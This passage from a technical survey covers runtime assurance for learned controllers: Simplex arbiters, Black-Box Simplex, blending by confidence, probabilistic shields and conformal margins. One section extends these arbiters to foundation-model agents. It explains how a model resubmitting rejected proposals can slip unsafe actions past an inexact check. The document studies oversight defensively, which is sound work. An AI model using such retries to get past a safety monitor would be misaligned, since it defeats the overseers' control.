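A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's arbiter therefore tests only whether the system would still be within the backup's *stability margin* after the command. If so, the arbiter gives the command the "benefit of doubt". The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the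 range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify. Faults in the complex part must not corrupt the backup or the arbiter, the backup must get computing time when it needs it, and the backup must work despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The arbiter also relies on a model to predict the next state and on sensors to measure the current one.

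Simplex can also protect sensing. Crenshaw applied it to a camera system that located cars in a laboratory, where wrong positions had led to collisions. Afterwards, the system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time, and a car stopped if its position was too uncertain. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also works on perception and lets the learned component and the safe one cooperate.

### When to switch

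Let β be the backup, *f* the model that predicts the next state, and U the set of unsafe states. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the backup's *recoverable region* R as the largest set with this property:

```
s ∈ R   implies   s ∉ U  and  f(s, β(s)) ∈ R
```

R is an invariant safe set only for this backup. If the backup brakes fully at 5 m/s², the car travelling at 20 m/s can hold its speed for another second from 60 m or more away. If the backup brakes more gently, at 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 50 m and the minimum distance for holding speed rises to 70 m. A weak backup therefore reduces performance even if it never takes over.

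If the designer can compute R in advance, the switching condition for a proposed action *a* is explicit:

```
execute a          if f(s, a) ∈ R
switch to β        otherwise
```

Otherwise the arbiter can simulate the backup from the predicted next state:

```
s₁ = f(s, a)       s₂ = f(s₁, β(s₁))       s₃ = f(s₂, β(s₂))   …

execute a          if s₁, …, s_N ∉ U  and  s_N ∈ R₀
switch to β        otherwise
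```

R₀ is a small set in which the backup is known to be safe forever, such as all states where the car stands still with its brakes on. If the car holds speed at 50 m and then brakes fully for one second, it still has 12.5 m left but can no longer avoid the obstacle. Without the condition on the final state, the proposal would pass if the simulation ended there.

If the model includes disturbances, each action can lead to many next states, and all of them have to pass. Computing such sets of possible states is called *reachability analysis*.

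*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a test that needs less computation because it doesn't predict the next state. The designer shrinks R by the largest change possible in one time step, and the arbiter switches whenever the current state is outside the smaller set. For the car, the spare stopping distance can shrink by up to 20 m in a second, so the arbiter switches at any distance below 60 m. At 50 m it switches even if the policy proposes to brake at 3 m/s², which would be safe.

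Precomputed switching conditions need little computing time during operation. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that they become too conservative when based on a restrictive certificate, while reachability analysis may be too slow for small onboard computers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers also have to design a new switching rule for each use case.

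### Black-Box Simplex

Proving the backup controller safe is often the hardest part, especially for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof. The backup may be unverified and even wrong, because the arbiter checks each plan the backup produces and always keeps the last plan that passed.

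A plan is a finite sequence of commands, and the machine repeats the last command forever once it gets there. The plan is *permanently safe* from a given state if the machine then never breaks a rule, whatever the modelled disturbances do. At each time step:

1. The policy proposes one command.
2. The backup proposes a plan that begins with this command.
3. If the arbiter can establish that the new plan is permanently safe, it stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
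4. The machine executes the first command of the stored plan. The arbiter deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the car's policy always proposes to hold speed, and the backup always adds full braking from the next second onwards:

| Distance at 20 m/s | Proposed plan | Predicted outcome | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | hold, then brake | stops 30 m short | accepts, car holds speed |
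| 70 m | hold, then brake | stops 10 m short | accepts, car holds speed |
| 50 m | hold, then brake | collision | rejects, car brakes |

At 50 m, the arbiter still has the "brake" action stored from the plan it accepted at 70 m. If it accepts no further plans, the car stops 10 m short of the obstacle. The guarantee holds even if the backup is faulty. If the backup had proposed at 70 m to hold speed and then accelerate, the arbiter would have rejected that plan and braked there.

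The safety theorem is that the machine never breaks a rule if it starts with a permanently safe plan and the arbiter accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at some step. The arbiter can replace it only with another permanently safe plan, so the stored plan remains permanently safe. The machine then executes the plan's first command, which by definition leads to a state that breaks no rule and from which the rest of the plan is permanently safe. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at the next step too. The proof requires no assumptions about the policy or the backup.

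An arbiter that rejects every plan also satisfies this theorem, but such a machine would only ever carry out its initial plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on *transparency*, which gives three conditions under which the machine executes the policy's command at every step:

- In every state the machine encounters, the policy's command is the start of at least one permanently safe plan.
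- The backup always finds such a plan if one exists.
- The arbiter accepts every permanently safe plan, and no others.

The theorem assumes that the backup finds a safe plan whenever the policy's command can begin one, and that the arbiter accepts every safe plan. The arbiter then stores the plan, and the machine executes its first command, which is the policy's. Real components rarely meet these two conditions. A numerical optimiser can miss a safe plan, and reachability analysis usually overestimates where the machine could end up, so the arbiter rejects some safe plans. The arbiter therefore overrides the policy more often than necessary, and the theorem gives no limit on how often.

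The system also stays safe if the backup enters an infinite loop or the check takes too long, because the arbiter then follows the stored plan. Safety still depends on an accurate model, because a stored plan cannot react to events. Uncertainty about the machine's position and speed grows over the length of the plan, and the arbiter has to allow for all of it.

In one test, twelve simulated robots crossed a circle at the same time. The arbiter rejected ten plans, all the robots reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units, above the required 1.7. A reachability check for seven robots with noisy sensors or disturbances took about two milliseconds, but these robots followed simple linear equations, for which such checks are fast.

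### Fifteen aircraft in one circle

Mehmood and colleagues' harder test used simulated F-16s, each with 16 state variables and nonlinear dynamics. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a circle, all flying towards the centre at 807 feet per second. The advanced controller is an ordinary autopilot that sends each one straight across, so they would collide without intervention.

Here, the neural networks are in the backup controller. They are compressed versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. For a pair of aircraft, the networks recommend either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There are several reasons to distrust them: the compression loses information, most analysis has covered only two aircraft, and the system assumes that a turn begins at once, although an F-16 has to roll first.

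Every two seconds, the backup simulates the flight ahead and lets the networks steer until it has a complete plan. The arbiter accepts the plan if no aircraft exceeds its flight limits, every pair stays at least 1,500 feet apart, and, by the end, every aircraft is nearly level and every pair has been moving apart for several seconds. After that, the aircraft can fly straight without meeting. The initial plan is for all the aircraft to fly clockwise circles forever.

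| Aircraft | Circle diameter | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone failed because they let aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, which counts as a near mid-air collision. With four, both versions were safe, but the aircraft made much larger detours under the networks alone. The fifteen aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

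These are single runs in a simulator without wind or sensor noise. They show that the method can work with bad components, but they don't measure how often the arbiter would intervene in real traffic. Computing speed also limits the method. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so one processor could look only about seven seconds ahead for fifteen aircraft within the two-second decision period. Crossing the circle takes almost two minutes. A real system would need parallel or faster computation, or it would spend much of its time on stored plans. The journal version, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance* (2025), reduces the drawbacks of switching in groups by safely blending commands from the two controllers.

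### Giving control back

In early Simplex systems, a policy that made one dangerous proposal stayed off until somebody re-enabled it. That is safe, but the machine may never finish its task. If the policy instead gets control back as soon as its next proposal passes the check, it and the backup controller can alternate rapidly.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, saw repeated switching between controllers in a simulation of two connected water tanks. Their advanced controller always kept the inlet open to hold as much water as possible. Once the tanks were nearly full, the backup kept closing the inlet and the advanced controller kept reopening it. No tank overflowed, but such switching can wear out valves, and in some systems alternating between two controllers that are each stable makes the system unstable. *Towards Safe Path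 Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore considers stability as well as safety in the design of the switch.

The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. Phan and colleagues propose two versions. In one, the arbiter simulates the policy for the next *T* steps and returns control only if it would not have to switch again in that time:

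```
return control     if  f(s_k, π(s_k)) ∈ R   for k = 0, …, T

where  s₀ = s  and  s_{k+1} = f(s_k, π(s_k))
```

Here π is the policy. The other version returns control once the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. Phan and colleagues used it for a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a time step of 0.1 seconds. At top speed, the arbiter switches if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, a distance equal to the rover's braking distance plus a margin. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

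A backup that only stopped the rover could leave it stranded between these two distances, so the rover's backup brakes, turns in a randomly chosen safe direction and drives on until the policy can take over again. Safety doesn't depend on the exact return condition, because the arbiter still checks every proposal after the handover.

### Retraining the policy after an override

Returning control to the policy makes little sense if it will repeat the same mistake. In Phan and colleagues' *Neural Simplex*, the policy continues to learn while the backup controller is in control. At each step, a program records the action the policy proposes, simulates it for one step and scores the result. An action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region gets a large penalty. The machine never executes these proposals, so the policy can learn safely from dangerous actions, provided the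 simulation is accurate.

The alternative is to train the policy on the safe actions that replaced its own. Phan and colleagues compared the two approaches on an inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms and a million training steps each. They then tested the policies from 1,000 random starting states and ended a run at the first unrecoverable action. Policies trained on the backup's actions failed in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. Policies penalised for their own unsafe proposals completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Training on the backup's actions does not discourage unsafe proposals, because the training data leaves out their consequences.

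The rover experiment tested retraining during operation. In 10,000 runs through a field of twelve obstacles, the arbiter had to switch in 456, which led to about 71,000 updates of the policy. Phan and colleagues then ran the old and new policies without the arbiter from the same 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Ordinary training with three million more samples helped less, probably because the retraining focused on situations where the policy had failed. The obstacles were the same throughout, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The new policy still needs the arbiter, since 8 unrecoverable actions in 1,000 runs is too many.

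In another test, the policy controlled an insulin pump for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood sugar dangerously, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the backup turns the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policy. After 400 runs with retraining, the arbiter never had to switch to the backup again. When the policy ran without the arbiter, it took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none of 1,000 afterward. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar, because turning off the pump does nothing against high blood sugar.

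### Proving more of the backup safe

Many switches are unnecessary because the backup could have kept the system safe from the states the policy was about to enter, but nobody had proved it. Maderbacher and colleagues start with a small recoverable region and enlarge it during operation. When the policy proposes to leave the known region, the arbiter tries to prove that the backup would be safe from the new states. If the proof succeeds, the arbiter adds these states to the region and lets the policy continue. If it fails, a repair program searches for a *patch*, a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region, and adds it to the backup.

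In their small example, a quantity *x* must stay between −3 and 8, and the advanced controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial analysis proves the backup safe for *x* from −1 to 2:

1. The advanced controller proposes a step to 4. The backup would reverse the rise from there, so the arbiter extends the region to 4.
2. It then proposes a step to 6. There the backup would let *x* go on rising past 8, so no proof is possible. The repair program finds the patch "down, down", which brings *x* back to 4, and the region grows to 6.
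3. A further repair extends the region to 8, the limit set by the rule.

The enlarged region is still recoverable. From each added state, the backup or the patch leads the system either into the old region, where it stays, or into a new set of states that it never leaves. None of these states is unsafe. The method also handles some rules with deadlines. For example, if the level in one of the water tanks falls below 0.12 m, it must rise to 0.3 m within 30 time units.

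Maderbacher and colleagues tested the method with a simulated racing car on versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. The backup controller steers to the centre of the track and stops. The arbiter needed many new proofs in the first lap and about 40 in each later lap. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, each new proof took less than a second, and a simple switching check took about 10 milliseconds. If a proof isn't ready in time, the backup takes over and the result helps only on later visits.

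The arbiter called the backup more often when it tried to extend the region by larger amounts, because proofs about larger sets fail more often. With the smallest setting, it extended the region 2,945 times in 7.5 laps and called the backup 123 times. With a setting four times as large, it extended the region 803 times and called the backup 268 times. Repair was much slower, taking 4 hours of computing for ten laps at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing repairs in a simulator before the car is used. Their model treats the car as a point that can change speed instantly, so the proof would not carry over to a real racing car.

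### Supervising learned robot motion

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses a symbolic controller as the backup for a robot arm. The arm learns from human demonstrations a function that gives the desired velocity at each position, and a tracking controller turns that velocity into accelerations. Beforehand, a program divides all positions and velocities into cells and computes a winning set W, the cells from which some choice of accelerations takes the arm to the goal without a collision despite the modelled disturbances.

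Ten times per second, the arbiter predicts which cells the arm could enter next. If all of them are in W, the arm executes the proposal. Otherwise the arbiter selects from a precomputed list of safe accelerations, with priority given to those close to the proposal and the learned path. This intervention resembles projection more than a full handover, and the arm returns to its learned path once it has passed the obstacle.

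The arm completed its task in 95.67% of 300 simulated trials, most of which included obstacles or pushes, and it never collided. With a filter based on control barrier functions instead, it succeeded in 65.67% and collided in 18%. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because that filter used settings from its original paper and was allowed to relax its constraints when it found no solution.

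Kumar and colleagues state five conditions for the guarantee. The model's transitions must include all real ones, the grid must represent the safe and goal regions soundly, and the arm must carry out the commanded accelerations within the assumed error. The obstacle map must also be correct, and the safety margin must cover the gripper and tool, because the model tracks only a single point. The model also omits the joints, and some trials failed because a joint reached its limit.

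They also claim that the arm is guaranteed to reach the goal, but the check only keeps the goal reachable, like the shield of Carr and colleagues. A learned motion that kept circling inside W would pass the check every time. Some of the failures were timeouts.

For moving obstacles, a server recomputes the winning set W while the arm moves. If it finds none, the arm may execute the learned proposal without a certificate. A stored plan, as in Black-Box Simplex, would be a better fallback, although an obstacle that moves in an unmodelled way could invalidate that too.

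### Foundation models under Simplex

Several proposals from 2026 would extend the architecture to controllers built on foundation models, such as language models that plan for a robot. In Zheng and colleagues' proposal, the arbiter blocks or modifies single actions when the problem is local, and hands over to a verified controller when the assumptions behind the model's use no longer hold. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that current systems have layers of safety checks but typically lack certified operating regions and verified fallbacks with formal switching conditions.

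These are research agendas, and none yet includes a proof for a working system. A designer can derive a recoverable region from a car's equations of motion, but there is no comparable model for an agent that sends messages or edits files. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the adaptation an open question, because language models fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than broken hardware. Even for a robot, the arbiter depends on a symbolic description of the scene, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the description may leave out a pedestrian.

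Language models also make it easy to try again after a rejection, which can undermine a check that is only statistically reliable. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider an arbiter that wrongly admits an unsafe proposal with probability α. If the model submits *k* unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is:

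```
1 − (1 − α)^k
```

If a check has a 5% chance (α) of admitting each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one is 40% for ten unsafe proposals and 92% for fifty. This can happen without any deception by the model. An exact check, like the one Black-Box Simplex assumes, avoids the problem because it never admits an unsafe proposal.

For inexact checks, Wan and colleagues' solution is to certify a whole set of actions before the arbiter looks at any proposal. If the set contains an unsafe action with probability at most α, then the chance of executing one is also at most α, however often the model tries and however it chooses. They prove that this condition is necessary as well, since a worst-case model would pick the unsafe action whenever the set contained one. Over *T* decisions, the total probability of breaking a rule is at most

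```
α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η
```

where η is the probability that the design-time proof, including the proof for the backup, doesn't hold. With 1,000 decisions at a risk of one in a million each, the sum contributes 0.1%. The bound stays the same if somebody replaces the model halfway through, as long as the model has no way to reach the motors except through the arbiter.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit for arbiters with incomplete information. Suppose the car's sensors can't distinguish a dry road from an icy one, and holding speed is safe only on the dry road. An arbiter that permits holding speed on the dry road 90% of the time then also permits it on ice 90% of the time. If the distributions of sensor readings on the two roads differ by a total variation distance δ, the arbiter still permits it on ice with probability at least 0.9 − δ. Better sensors can lower this bound by increasing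 δ, which better proofs about the backup can't do.

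## What can be proved about weighting by confidence

An arbiter that weights by confidence, unlike a Simplex arbiter, can let both components influence the same action. This can make a machine faster, smoother or quicker to learn. Whether the resulting action is safe depends on which actions are safe in the current state and on what the weight measures.

### The main formulas

Let *w* be a weight between 0 and 1. The common ways to combine a policy with a planner are:

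```
average        u = w · u_policy + (1 − w) · u_planner
choice         u = u_policy with probability w, otherwise u_planner
product        p(u) ∝ p_policy(u) · p_planner(u)
reweighting    p(u) ∝ p_policy(u) · P(safe | u)
```

Here *u* is the executed command and p(*u*) is its probability. The sign ∝ means the arbiter rescales the results to add up to 1. A rule that always picks the more confident component is a choice with *w* equal to 0 or 1. In the last formula, the symbolic side proposes no action and only estimates how likely each action is to be safe.

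Trautman's *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) calls the average *linear blending* and describes it as the standard way to combine a human operator's commands with a machine's, for example in assistive wheelchairs. The mathematics is the same if a neural network replaces the operator. The weight may be constant or change with the situation. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) classifies *residual reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns a correction to add to a classical controller's command, as a fixed-weight method.

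### Averages that cause a collision

At 50 m, the braking car could still stop in time after one second of an equal mix between the planner's full braking and the policy's proposal to hold speed. At 45 m it cannot, because after that second it has about 26 m left and needs almost 31 m to stop, even with full braking. If the car keeps to the mix, it needs 80 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, whereas full braking from the start would have stopped it in 40 m.

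Averaging can also fail when both proposals are safe. If the policy proposes swerving left around an obstacle and the planner proposes swerving right by the same angle, the average is straight ahead, into the obstacle. Trautman describes the same failure for a robot in a field of obstacles and adds that it can be very hard to predict when it will occur. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* warns of a related problem, in which conflicting commands cancel out and the machine settles into an unintended equilibrium.

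*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) argues that the problem arises because, under linear blending, the machine finishes its own planning before it takes the operator's intentions into account. Trautman instead proposes modelling the possible futures of the operator, the robot and its surroundings together, and executing the most probable combination. The robot could then choose its second-best route because that route agrees with the operator's. Trautman's proof that this method is optimal holds for a particular probability model, which designers have to approximate in practice. The 2016 examples are thought experiments.

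### When every mixture is safe

Let K(*s*) be the set of actions that, from state *s*, lead only to states in a given invariant safe set. If K(*s*) contains both proposals and is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, then every weighted average of the proposals is safe.

For any *w* from 0 to 1, the average lies on the line segment between the two proposals, so by convexity it is in K(*s*), and the next state is in the safe set. If the condition holds at every step, the machine stays in the safe set forever. This is true however the weight is chosen, even if it comes from a badly wrong estimate of confidence.

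Convexity of the safe set is also necessary if the arbiter is to blend any two safe proposals, with any weight, and always get a safe action. If the set isn't convex, there are two safe actions with an unsafe one on the line between them, and some weight will select it.

At 45 m, with one decision per second, the safe braking rates run from about 3.63 to 5 m/s². These rates form a single interval, which is convex, so the arbiter could safely mix a proposal of 4 m/s² with full braking in any proportion. Holding speed is outside the interval, which is why the equal mix failed. The safe steering angles around an obstacle form two intervals with a gap between them, so the theorem does not apply to mixing the two swerves.

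When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, each control barrier function imposes a linear inequality on the command. The commands that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex set, provided that the hardware limits do too. A convex set that contains both swerves also contains driving straight ahead, so if driving straight ahead is unsafe, a valid barrier function must reject at least one swerve, even though both would avoid the obstacle.

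A random choice between two safe proposals is safe even if the set of safe actions is not convex, because the machine executes one proposal unchanged. If the policy's proposal is unsafe, the machine executes it with probability *w*. The proof therefore applies only after the arbiter has checked both proposals. The arbiter could use the same check to veto unsafe proposals, and the weight would then only select among safe actions.

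### Weights tied to the safety margin

Averaging is also provably safe with one unsafe proposal if the weight depends on the distance to danger. Let *h* be the safety margin, which is zero at the boundary of the safe set. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) mixes a human operator's command with a backup's, using an exponential weight of this kind:

```
u = λ · u_operator + (1 − λ) · u_backup        λ = 1 − e^(−β · max(h, 0))
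```

The constant β sets how quickly the operator gains influence as the margin grows. The machine would have to cross the boundary of the safe set to leave it, but λ is zero there and the backup has full control. For the car, the margin is *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, which is 5 m at a distance of 45 m. With β = 0.1 per metre, a policy that holds speed gets a weight of 0.39, and the car brakes at about 3 m/s². The margin then shrinks at the rate λ*v*. Since λ falls to zero with the margin, the margin never becomes negative.

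Like the barrier-function theorem, this argument assumes continuous control. If the controller decided only once per second, 3 m/s² would not be enough. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter of this type for the VISTA F-16 jet, where the first command can come from a human or an AI system.

These filters give smoother commands than switching but lose some performance. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) compares a blend with projection by a quadratic program. Near the boundary, the blend is a compromise between the main controller's goal and maximum braking, not the best safe command. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* adds that a weight chosen to be safe in every state may bring in the backup before it is needed. On the racing drone, the two commands can balance near the virtual fence and leave the drone hovering there, so the backup should steer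 the drone away from the fence.

### Bayesian controller fusion

The weights in those filters do not measure confidence at all. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, use weights that do. They describe each proposal by a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and multiply the two distributions. The result is again a normal distribution:

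```
mean      = (μ_policy · σ²_planner + μ_planner · σ²_policy) / (σ²_policy + σ²_planner)

variance  = σ²_policy · σ²_planner / (σ²_policy + σ²_planner)
```

The more uncertain component has less influence on the mean. To estimate the policy's uncertainty, Rana and colleagues train an *ensemble* of ten networks that start from different random values. The variance combines each network's own spread with the disagreement between networks, which tends to grow in unfamiliar states. The uncertainty of the other component, a classical controller, came mostly from a minimum value that the designer chose. In the navigation task, values from 0.5 to 1 worked best, and the policy failed to learn with much smaller or larger ones.

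Suppose that at 45 m the planner proposes 5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the policy proposes zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. The policy's weight is 0.1, and the combined mean is 4.5 m/s², which is safe. But the arbiter draws the action at random from the combined distribution, and about 3% of the draws fall below 3.63 m/s². If the policy's standard deviation were also 0.5, the combined mean would drop to 2.5 m/s².

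The combined variance does not depend on the difference between the two means. In the second case the combined standard deviation is 0.35, smaller than that of either proposal, even though the proposals contradict each other and neither component proposed 2.5 m/s². Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their method averages confident, opposing proposals and that the result may be unsafe. They suggest using a distribution with several peaks instead.

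Their results are still good evidence for weighting. The trained policies outperformed the classical controllers by 116% in a navigation task and 282% in a robot arm task, compared with 95% and 110% for residual reinforcement learning. In one navigation experiment, training with the fused controller caused no collisions, while each of the four other methods that used the classical controller caused several.

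A real robot drove two routes through a cluttered office. The policy alone collided on both. The classical controller took 274 and 277 seconds, and the fused controller took 135 and 117 seconds without a collision. On a real robot arm, the fused and classical controllers both succeeded in 98.2% of trials, against 78.6% for the policy alone. But two office routes are little evidence about rare failures, and the safety in unfamiliar places came from classical controllers that the researchers had tuned to be cautious.

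### Handing over control during training

A designer may want the classical controller only as a teacher. Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, start with a working but suboptimal baseline controller and gradually hand control to the policy. A *critic*, which is a network that estimates future reward, makes part of the decision:

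```
execute the policy's action      if  Q(s, a_policy) ≥ Q* + ν   or   U ≤ p · λ^k
execute the baseline's action    otherwise
```

Q is the critic's estimate, Q\* is its highest value so far in the current episode, and ν is a margin. U is a random number between 0 and 1, and *k* is the number of steps since the episode began. Between episodes, the training program raises *p* and λ until both equal 1, and from then on the policy always acts.

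Of the methods compared, this one reached the goal most often throughout training, even after the baseline was removed. Bolychev and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions, a lower bound on the probability that the final policy reaches the goal region and stays there. They say that the method does not guarantee any safety constraint. If the critic overestimates the value of a dangerous action, the arbiter gives control to the policy just when it is dangerous to do so. Any rule that picks the more confident component has this weakness, because it favours a component whose confidence is too high.

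### Reweighting actions by their estimated safety

*Probabilistic logic shields* ask how likely an action is to be safe, which is closer to what the arbiter needs to know than the policy's confidence in it. In an example by Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, a sensor reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's chance of being safe and rescales:

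```
π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)
```

The denominator is the policy's average chance of choosing a safe action. If the policy accelerates or brakes with equal probability and braking is always safe, this average is 0.64. Under the shield, the car accelerates with probability 0.14/0.64, or about 22%, and its chance of a safe action rises from 64% to 84%.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never lowers the chance of a safe action. Let X be the safety probability of an action drawn from the original policy. The shielded policy is safe with probability E[X²]/E[X], where E denotes the average. Since E[X²] is never smaller than E[X]², this is at least E[X], the original chance. The improvement equals the variance of X divided by its average, so it is zero if all actions are equally risky.

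This guarantee is much weaker than that of a shield that blocks actions above a risk threshold. As *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) notes, probabilistic logic shields let unsafe actions occur occasionally. Unsafe actions can occur often if the policy strongly prefers them. A policy that accelerates 99% of the time still does so about 97% of the time under the shield, and the chance of a crash is about 69%. The proof also relies on the probabilities in the shield's model, so it doesn't bound the real crash rate if the sensor is overconfident.

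In two grid games and a car-racing game, Yang and colleagues' policies had about half as many violations during training as policies without a shield, and about a quarter fewer than policies with a shield that simply rejected unsafe actions. Their training method also penalised the policy for risky choices, so the reduction is not due to the formula alone. Violations fell to zero only in the easiest setting, with stationary fires and perfect sensors. In the racing game, the shield that rejected unsafe actions caused 18% more violations than no shield, because its sensors did not account for the car's inertia.

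Looking further ahead helps but quickly becomes expensive. In one of the grid games, going from one step to three reduced violations by about 30%. With four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, therefore train a network to estimate the safety of a whole manoeuvre *o*, such as driving to the next intersection:

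```
P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · … · P(safe | s_T−1, a_T−1) ]
```

The average covers all the ways the manoeuvre could unfold. If a manoeuvre has 50 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the product is about 0.61. Ascari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated street map where the vehicle had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move. Violations fell by 98% compared with a one-step shield when they trained the network beforehand, and by 75% when it learned alongside the policy. They assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. They also proved that the equation has exactly one solution if manoeuvres have a maximum length, but this does not limit how far the network's estimates can be from that solution.

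### How far to trust a confidence score

Disagreement within an ensemble is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Early in training, Rana and colleagues' ten networks sometimes all output values close to zero. The ensemble therefore appeared fairly certain when it had trained least, though the networks diverged after a few updates.

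A score is *calibrated* if it matches observed frequencies, so that decisions with a score of 0.9 turn out right 90% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a score useful to an arbiter. A policy that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not show when to use the planner instead.

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a margin with a proven error rate. Suppose a designer tests a camera system that estimates the distance to an obstacle, and its largest overestimate in 999 scenes is 3 m. If the next scene comes from the same source, the arbiter can subtract 3 m from the estimate, and the result will exceed the true distance with a probability of at most one in a thousand. The margin fails only if the new scene has the largest overestimate of all 1,000, and each scene is equally likely to be that one, however accurate the camera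 system is.

But this is an average over scenes, and the error rate can be far higher in a particular state. If 1% of scenes are foggy and the margin fails in 10% of those and nowhere else, the overall rate is still one in a thousand. This matters because a policy and a planner are more likely to disagree in unusual scenes, and the arbiter has to rely on the margin when they disagree. The designer can calibrate separately for fog, but getting the same error rate takes another 999 scenes, all foggy, and the result is still only an average over foggy scenes. The proof also requires that new scenes resemble the old ones, which may stop being true once a policy trains against the margin.

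Assistance can also distort the signal that regulates it. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) consider an arbiter that adjusts an autopilot's assistance to the human pilot's workload. Faulty assistance changes the flight path, which changes the measured workload, so the arbiter may keep admitting the faulty assistance. They derive the workload limits from a simulated flight without assistance and restrict how far the real aircraft may depart from that flight. The arbiter can always meet these limits by switching the assistance off. In simulations of an F-16, the method stopped the limits from drifting in four scenarios with unsafe assistance. The proof assumes linear models of the aircraft and the pilot.

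### Small error rates add up

An arbiter with an error rate of one in a thousand can still make many errors, because it makes many decisions. At ten decisions per second, it makes 36,000 in an hour, so the expected number of errors is 36,000 × 0.001 = 36, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of an error-free minute is 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 55%.

Many errors do no harm because the next decision corrects them a tenth of a second later. But errors with a common cause, such as fog, tend to cluster. If all 36 occurred in a row, they would last 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 72 m. Reducing the expected number to one per 1,000 hours would require an error rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. A conformal margin with that error rate requires about 36 million calibration scenes.

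### Checking the proposal instead

An arbiter can avoid these problems by testing what the policy proposes and ignoring how confident it is. In *Dual Process Motion Planning*, a small neural network proposes a complete route through a two-dimensional map with obstacles. The arbiter simulates the route and accepts it only if it reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise it calls a slower solver. One version used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of the route, and the other used a barrier-function filter. The test covered six types of map with 500 tasks each:

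| Planner | Tasks solved | Mean time | Route quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 36.4% | 0.23 s | 0.60 |
| Model predictive control alone | 84.8% | 5.71 s | 0.84 |
| Policy, then model predictive control | 85.1% | 4.98 s | 0.78 |
| Barrier filter alone | 82.0% | 0.66 s | 0.80 |
| Policy, then barrier filter | 84.1% | 0.98 s | 0.73 |

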